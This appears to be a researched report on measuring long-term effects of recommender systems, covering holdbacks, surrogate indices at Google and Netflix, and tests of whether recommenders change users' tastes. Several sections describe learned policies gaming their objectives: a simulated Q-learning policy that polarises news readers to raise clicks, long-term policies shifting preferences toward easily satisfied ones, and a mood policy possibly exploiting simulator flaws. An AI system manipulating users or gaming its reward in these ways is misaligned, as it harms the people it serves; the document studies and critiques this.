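Long holdbacks are expensive to maintain and deny some users a service the company thinks is better. They also become harder to interpret over time. If engineers improve the new policy every few weeks, the difference between the groups after a year reflects all of those changes. Even if nobody changes the code, a policy that keeps learning from new data will differ from the one that launched.

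Published holdbacks are also an unusual sample. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams tend to end ordinary tests early when the effect is very large, and they usually reserve dedicated long-term holdbacks for the most important changes. Applying the average pattern from these holdbacks to a new recommendation policy would therefore be risky.

### Giving both groups the same policy afterwards

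A holdback measures a policy's total effect, which combines the effect of what the policy shows with the effect of how users have changed. Google's search advertising team wanted to separate the two in its study of "ads blindness", in which people who keep seeing poor adverts become less likely to click on any advert.

Comparing the early and late weeks of a long test didn't work well. The immediate effect of a change in advertising varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and those variations can be larger than the change in users' habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, say that they found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model. They changed the experiment instead:

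1. In a pre-period, both groups receive policy A, which checks that they behave alike.
2. During treatment, usually for about three months, one group receives policy B and the other stays on A.
3. In a post-period, both groups receive A again.

Since both groups now receive the same policy, any difference between them beyond chance must come from the policies they had before. In an invented example, people click on 5.0% of adverts under A and 5.5% under B. In the post-period, when everyone gets A, the group that had A still clicks on 5.0%, but the group that had B clicks on 4.9%. Three months of B have made people 2% less likely to click on the adverts A shows them, even though B gets more clicks while it runs.

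The drawback is that the team has to wait until the treatment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a group whose members receive B for only one day at a time. Each day they draw new members from a large pool of people who normally receive A. Comparing these newcomers with people who have had B for weeks shows the effect of experience, because both groups receive B on that day. The team used this method to follow ten changes to Google's adverts, and in each case people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

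The results led Google to reduce the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the reduction benefited both users and the business, although short tests might have supported showing more adverts.

A post-period is harder to interpret for a personalised recommender. After three months of different recommendations, the two groups have different click histories, which the policy takes as input, so the same policy may show them different items. To find out whether the people themselves have changed, including their tastes, the company would have to show both groups the same items or hide data from the treatment period from the policy. People who have already left have no click rates in the post-period, so the company needs to count them separately.

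### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

When a company can't wait for the outcome it cares about, it can predict that outcome from an earlier measurement, called a surrogate. A surrogate index is a prediction of the outcome based on one or more surrogates. The company then compares the average prediction for each group in the test.

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google (2022) looked for patterns in people's behaviour that could serve as rewards in place of return visits. Return visits are hard to optimise directly because they are sparse in the data and only weakly connected to any single recommendation, according to the abstract on Google's research site. The researchers report that the surrogates improved long-term user experience in several live experiments on a large recommendation platform. In these experiments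 the surrogates helped to choose what people saw, which is a harder test than predicting return visits in old logs.

Netflix has published a larger check of surrogates as predictors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days:

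predicted average = b₀ + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + … + b₁₄Y₁₄

where Y₁ is the outcome on the first day, Y₂ the outcome on the second, and so on. They estimated the weights b from the same users' behaviour before the test or from another test of a similar kind. They then asked whether the prediction led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data: a significant gain, a significant loss or neither.

The 14-day prediction and the 63-day result agreed about 95% of the time. For launch decisions, the prediction had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%. So for every 100 versions with a significant gain over 63 days, the prediction would have identified 65, along with about 17 versions that showed no significant gain. None of the versions it identified showed a significant loss.

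Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are worth the missed gains. A company would need about 53% more tests to make up for a recall of 65%, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks would allow up to four times as many. Their argument assumes that the company has enough good ideas to test and that extra tests cost little.

The 95% agreement is less impressive given that most versions had no significant effect. The 63-day data showed no significant effect in about 79% of cases, so a rule that always predicted this result would have been right that often without finding a single gain. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The prediction found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, 7.5 percentage points more than the 63-day data. The two methods must therefore have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases, which would limit agreement to 92.5%.

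The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the prediction already includes part of the result it is meant to predict. An average can hide a reversal. Suppose a new policy raises viewing by 1% for 14 days, then lowers it by 0.2% for the next 49. The 63-day average is still about +0.07%, although people have been watching less for seven weeks.

### When a surrogate fails

A surrogate index depends on the surrogacy assumption, which is that all of the policy's effect on the later outcome passes through the early measurements. The company also has to know how those measurements affect the later outcome, and that relationship has to be the same for the new policy as in the data used to estimate it.

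In an invented example, a company's logs show that people who watch one more video a week are 2 percentage points more likely to return the following month. A new policy increases viewing by half a video a week, so using viewing as a surrogate predicts a 1-point rise in the return rate. But half of the relationship in the logs exists because keen users both watch more and return more, so the extra viewing raises the rate by only 0.5 points. The policy also gets some of its views from misleading titles, which reduce people's trust and lower the rate by 0.8 points. The true effect is a 0.3-point fall in the return rate.

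The first error is confounding, and the second is an effect that bypasses the surrogate. More data of the same kind would make the prediction more precise but wouldn't correct either error. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogate indices often have narrow confidence intervals that don't account for these errors. The narrow intervals around YouTube Music's simulated effects had the same problem. In the Pandora experiment, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects and sometimes got the sign wrong.

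If a permanent policy change keeps influencing people after the test, the first two weeks can't contain its whole effect. The method in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* therefore uses the policy assignment as well as early measurements and facts about each user. The journal version reports that the method outperformed existing ones on two WeChat experiments, each with more than a million users.

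A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team starts to optimise it. One workshop participant gave the example of activity on day 7, which might predict activity on day 60 in past tests. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Surrogates are therefore open to the same kind of exploitation as simulators.

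The best protection is to learn the surrogate from past experiments, where the differences between groups have a known cause. Netflix used 123 past tests to compare launch rules based on an old and a new surrogate, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). It adopted the new surrogate and has since calculated it for 257 tests. Few companies have that many relevant tests, especially long ones. Meta has also tried asking people directly. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, proposes a survey about whether a piece of content makes people intend to return, though they may not act on that intention.

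### Simulator-trained policies over several months

Long tests of a single change are feasible. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have run such tests for three months or more. Their published examples involve adverts, notifications, badges and prices, and none is described as a test of a policy trained on simulated users.

None of the published accounts from Taobao, DiDi or Spotify described here includes a test that tracked a policy trained on simulated users for months, and neither does the 2025 and 2026 work on long-term testing. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

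The simulators also produce no long-range forecast to check. Taobao's simulator replaces each customer at the end of a session, Spotify's covers a single playlist, and Sim2Rec's simulated runs last at most five days. A long live test could show whether these policies did lasting good or harm, but not whether the simulators had predicted it. To test long-range predictions, a team would need simulated users who can lose interest, leave and come back. It could publish the predicted effect on return visits for each week, then keep a random group of real users on the old policy for three months and compare the measured weekly effect with the prediction.

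## Measuring whether a recommender changes what users want

Suppose people watch more science fiction after a video service changes its recommendation policy. They may have come to like the genre more, or the new policy may show more of it or be better at finding existing fans. Only the first is a preference shift, meaning that people would now choose differently if offered the same options as before. The published live tests at Taobao, DiDi, Spotify and YouTube can't distinguish between these explanations.

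### How a log can suggest a change in taste

In an invented example, half of a service's users are science fiction fans, who click on 80% of the science fiction videos they see. The other half click on 20%. The service shows everyone one such video, and 50% of people click. It then shows a second one only to the people who clicked on the first. Fans make up 80% of this group, so 68% click this time. The logged click rate rises from 50% to 68%, although nobody's taste has changed.

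Something similar may have happened on a large short-video platform. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to get some sleep. During the campaign week, these users' late-night usage rose by 14.75% and their overall usage by 2.18%. Their usage stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

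Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed them more related content. On this account, the recommender's estimates of people's tastes changed, but the tastes themselves did not.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but a week of celebrity videos could also have made some people like them more, and the recommender would have reacted to the extra clicks in the same way. The researchers support their explanation with platform data on what people saw, how they responded and how the effects varied with their earlier exposure to such content. These data make a simple novelty effect less likely, but a change in taste is harder to rule out when the two groups keep receiving different feeds.

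### Offering both groups the same choices

A better test would stop the recommender from influencing the options:

1. Assign people at random to the new policy or the old one, and wait long enough for tastes to change.
2. Offer both groups the same neutral choices. The items shouldn't depend on anyone's history, and their order should be random.
3. Repeat the neutral choices after a delay, perhaps three months, during which both groups receive recommendations that ignore what happened in step 1.

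This goes a step further than the Google advertising study, which gave both groups the same policy after treatment but not the same options.

The next table gives invented results for the share of people's choices that are science fiction. It includes an optional measurement in which both groups go back to the old policy before making the neutral choices.

| Measurement | New-policy group | Old-policy group | Gap |
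|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Both groups on the old policy, with full histories | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| Neutral choices | 21% | 20% | 1 point |

Six of the ten points disappear when the new policy stops, so they came from what it was showing. Another three disappear when the options no longer depend on people's histories, which suggests the system had learned something about those people. The last point may be a shift in preferences. This split is approximate because a personalised system can amplify a small change in taste.

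Based on the neutral choices, the policy made people 5% more interested in science fiction. If the team had looked only at the log from the treatment period, it might have reported an increase of 50%.

Even this small gap could have another cause. Suppose 5% of the new-policy group quit the service, and none of those people would have chosen science fiction. The genre's share among the remaining users rises from 20% to 21% without anyone changing their mind. The team should therefore offer the neutral choices to everyone it assigned to the experiment, including people who have left the service.

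If each person makes one choice, a test also needs about 26,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference with statistical significance. With 10,000 per group, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points, larger than the difference.

The delay in step 3 helps distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. Someone who has just watched a lot of science fiction may be in the mood for more, or sick of it. If the recommender still used the treatment-period data during the delay, it could keep the two groups' viewing different and prevent a temporary effect from fading.

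Large platforms can easily assign users at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of other titles. The experiment was designed to check a model of how recommendations affect viewing. If the platform then offered all eight groups the same neutral choices, such an experiment would also test whether their tastes had changed.

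### What a policy can change in simulated users

Most of the simulators in the published cases either don't model users' tastes or hold them fixed, so a policy can't change them. The table lists the things a policy can change that affect a simulated user's later responses.

| Simulator | What the policy can alter | Longest duration | Did the live policy train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | Whether the customer stays for another page | One session | Yes |
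| DiDi (Sim2Rec) | The driver's recorded state | Five simulated days | Yes |
| Spotify, training model | Nothing | None | Yes |
| Spotify, scoring model | Responses to later tracks | One playlist | No |
| YouTube Music | The user's patience | One onboarding session | No |
| SlateQ | Interest in each topic and time left | One session | No |

Taobao's simulator samples new customers independently of the policy, and Spotify's training model ignores track order. Only SlateQ's simulation explicitly lets recommendations change users' interests, but YouTube's live policy wasn't trained in that simulation.

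Holding users' tastes fixed in the simulator offers some protection, because the policy can't be rewarded in training for changing them. The policy could still change real users' tastes by accident, and the simulation wouldn't show it. For instance, if Taobao's search policy put bestsellers at the top for months, some shoppers might come to prefer them.

Adding a memory to the simulated users doesn't solve the problem by itself. Spotify's scoring model would learn that people who finish one jazz track tend to finish the next, whether the first track made them like jazz or they already did. Because Spotify shuffled the tracks in its training data, the data could show whether playing one track affects the response to a later one, but only within a session.

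Ordinary logs can make it look as if a recommender changed users' preferences when it didn't. Suppose a recommender shows fans ten science fiction videos a week and everyone else two. Fans click on 80% and the others on 20%. A simulator that can't identify the fans might predict that seeing more science fiction makes people like it. A policy trained on that simulator would show everyone far more science fiction, because doing so creates fans in the simulation. The hidden influence on DiDi's drivers causes the same kind of error, and randomly varying what people see would help correct it.

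Policies trained on logs of real users over several visits have more chance to learn real shifts in what users want. For example, if some videos made YouTube's viewers easier to please, SlateQ's live policy could have given those videos a higher long-term value. The live test measured only viewing time, so it wouldn't show whether this had happened.

### Why long-term training could reward changing tastes

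A viewer who loves one common type of video will click more reliably than someone with broad, changeable interests. A policy trained on long-term engagement therefore gains by making the second viewer more like the first, while a myopic policy does not, because the extra clicks come too late to count toward its objective. The long-term objective rewards those clicks equally whether the policy found what the viewer likes or changed it.

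In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this problem user tampering. They model each user as having hidden interests that influence future clicks. A recommendation can change those interests, and the later clicks count as reward. They define a learned policy as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

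A researcher can apply this definition directly in a simulator by training the policy twice, once with the effect on preferences switched off. This doesn't work with real users because the researcher can't switch off that effect.

To show that an algorithm can learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users of a political news service. Each user received 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Under a hand-written rule, each right-wing article increased this user's later chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. The rule worked the other way round for right-wing users. It was loosely based on research finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

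They then trained a policy with Q-learning. For the left-wing users, the policy tended to follow three stages:

1. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although the user was unlikely to click on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles to a user who had become more likely to click on them.

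The policy treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped, and it repeated the pattern with left- and right-wing users who were not in the training set. It didn't do this to the centrist user, whose interests the rule did not change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple alternative, which recommended random sources for the first third of the session and then the source with the best click rate. Its total reward was similar, which they consider a reason for more concern, since training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy anyway. The result also suggests that a company could avoid that strategy with little loss of reward in this setting. The alternative isn't entirely harmless, though, because its random phase includes some articles from the opposing side.

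### Penalising shifts before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose checking a policy for effects on users' preferences before real users see it. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to estimate each user's current preferences and predict their next ones. The model then simulates how preferences would develop under the new policy.

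The method assumes the designer already knows how people choose from a list, given their preferences. Without some such assumption, the model couldn't be used to tell whether someone stopped clicking on jazz because they liked it less or because they had become less attentive.

To decide which shifts to worry about, the team used two imperfect reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations. The second is meant to approximate how tastes would change without a recommender. The penalised policy maximises the sum of three scores for the chosen items, one based on the user's current preferences and one on each reference point.

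Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards those they expected to be easier to satisfy. Users with some preferences also made more predictable choices, so a recommender could score higher by shifting users towards those preferences. The table shows average scores per simulated user.

| How the score values the chosen items | Myopic policy | Long-term policy | Penalised long-term policy |
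|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first row corresponds to an ordinary engagement metric, on which the long-term policy beats the myopic one by 31%. However, the items users chose under the long-term policy had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls that reduction "slight", which seems optimistic, since a company might reject a policy over a loss of 1%.

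These scores came from training and testing on the invented users themselves. In practice, a company would have only the model learned from logs, so the team also trained policies on that model and used it to estimate their scores. For the unpenalised policy, the estimated total across the three scores was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. For the penalised policy, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The estimates ranked the two policies correctly but greatly overstated the total for the one that shifted preferences most. A company could have relied on them to choose between the two policies, but could have been badly misled if it had used them to check whether a policy met a safety threshold.

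The penalty also discourages some welcome changes. For example, a recommender might introduce someone to opera, which they come to love and would never have found through random recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related objection to rewarding a system according to an old model of a user's interests. If the user becomes interested in politics on their own, the system may keep ignoring that interest.

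### How much depends on the invented users

Both simulations show that long-term training can reward a recommender for changing users' preferences, but not how often that happens on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation "greatly simplified". Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the algorithm would respond to the incentive to change preferences, and say that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

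The size of the invented effect matters a lot. Suppose, for simplicity, that each right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by a fixed factor. The next table compares showing only left-wing articles with the best plan that starts with at least one right-wing article.

| Increase per right-wing article | Articles in session | Expected clicks, left-wing only | Expected clicks, right-wing first |
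|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 1% | 30 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

With a 10% increase and 30 articles, the best plan starts with seven right-wing articles. This loses about two clicks at first but raises the click rate on the remaining 23 articles from 40% to 75%. With a 1% increase, tampering never raises the total number of clicks. It also doesn't raise the total in a session of five articles, because too few articles remain to make up for the lost clicks.

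Supporters of reinforcement learning can therefore reply that the published systems optimize only over short periods: one playlist at Spotify, 4 to 10 hours for YouTube's REINFORCE system, and about two weeks at Meta. If tastes take months to change, changing them would add little to the reward these systems are trained to maximize.

This reply works for slow changes, but a few hours can contain dozens of recommendations. If a taste can change within an evening, a 10-hour horizon is long enough to reward the change. A short horizon also doesn't prevent accidental shifts. The myopic policy in Carroll and colleagues' simulation pushed preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, but less strongly.

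### What a Google researcher said about YouTube

At a conference in February 2019, Minmin Chen of Google Brain, who led the REINFORCE project, said of its effect on viewers, "We can really lead the users towards a different state", in contrast to recommending familiar content. The *New Statesman*, which repeated the quotation from a *New York Times* article, described the algorithm as designed to expand users' tastes and so keep them on the site longer.

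According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), the *Times* reporter had come across a video of a technical talk by a Google Brain researcher. The setting matters because in reinforcement learning, a user's "state" is what the system knows about them, so it changes whenever they click on something new. Leading someone to a different state could mean changing their tastes or just getting them to watch a different kind of video.

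Chen and her colleagues' 2018 paper reports a wider range of recommendations, but that doesn't establish whether users' tastes widened. A search found no published Google data on this, though the company may have had some internally.

### What people believe about films they haven't seen

One of the closest measurements on real people comes from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender at the University of Minnesota. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a six-month experiment there and analysed data from 1,006 volunteers. They took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings for each person and randomly divided them into three equal sets:

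- control films, which the experiment neither recommended nor asked about
- exposure-only films, which could appear in a survey but not among the person's top recommendations
- recommendation films, which could appear in both

The team matched films by predicted rating before dividing them, so the sets should have been equally appealing. The survey showed a film's title and poster but not its predicted rating. The team asked people who hadn't seen the film how they would rate it and how sure they were.

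By the team's stricter measure of viewing, people watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of the recommended films, counting only films that the experiment showed and those matched with them. The gap between the last two figures suggests that recommendations do more than make people aware of a film. Some of the gap could come from extra exposure, since recommended films also appeared on the homepage.

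Recommendations had no detectable average effect on people's expected ratings of films or their certainty, but they did have an effect when people started out unsure. For someone at the highest level of uncertainty, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the platform's prediction, on a five-star scale. The true effect may be larger, because the comparison excludes people who watched a film after seeing it recommended, and their beliefs may have changed the most.

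A change in beliefs can change what people choose without changing their tastes. Someone may watch a thriller because they have learned that it is better than the poster suggests, while liking thrillers as much as before. The simple definition would count this as a preference shift, because they would choose differently from the same list. A neutral-choice test that aims to measure taste more narrowly should give both groups the same information about each item. It could also ask people to rate short samples, so that they don't have to guess.

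The MovieLens lab later collected more answers and released them in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024). It pairs people's expected ratings with logs of what the service recommended to them, so that other researchers can study how recommendations affect beliefs. The prompts asking for these ratings ran on the MovieLens homepage from March 2023 to May 2024, according to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), which also argues that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. If so, that is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure tastes by asking people.

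A search found no newer trials that randomly assigned people to different recommenders and then compared their tastes on the same neutral choices. MovieLens would be a good place to run one, since it already asks people about films outside their top recommendations. Collecting many answers from each person would partly make up for its small number of users.

### Training a music policy to improve mood

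LUCID, the health company behind the music system that Chan and colleagues describe, tries to change how listeners feel. Its users report their mood before and after a session as valence (how pleasant they feel) and arousal (how energetic they feel). Mood is a passing state, which makes it a different target from taste, but LUCID's project is the only one of these that trained a policy to change something inside the user.

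The team fitted a simulator, which it called a "world model", to logs from 939 users. It then trained a policy to choose songs with better predicted effects on mood. Compared with a copy of the existing policy, the new one raised predicted valence by 4.0% and predicted arousal by 3.7%. Predicted song ratings fell by 4.2%, and the predicted share of each song that people played fell by 5.2%.

The 939 people supplied data for the simulator but did not take part in a trial of the new policy, so these gains are not live results. Although Chan and colleagues describe the system as deployed, they report no live comparison with a control group. They acknowledge that the gains may come partly from the policy exploiting flaws in the simulator, and call online evaluation under clinical oversight "the remaining validation step".

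The model's accuracy is also weaker support than it seems. For people it had not trained on, it explained about 43% of the variation in valence after a session and 38% in arousal. When the team retrained it without information about the recommended song, those figures were 40% and 38%. The model could therefore predict someone's mood from their history almost as well without knowing the next song, but to choose better songs it has to predict the difference a song makes.

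The simulator's predictions for unusual songs are hard to believe. Predicted valence, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.480 with the copied policy and 0.202 with random songs. Random songs may well be worse, but the simulator's predictions change most for the combinations of song and listener that the logs cover least.

The policy's training objective rewarded higher arousal, although LUCID's app also has modes for calm and sleep. A policy could therefore score well on that objective while keeping people awake when they want to sleep. Chan and colleagues leave it to future work to switch the objective according to what the listener wants.
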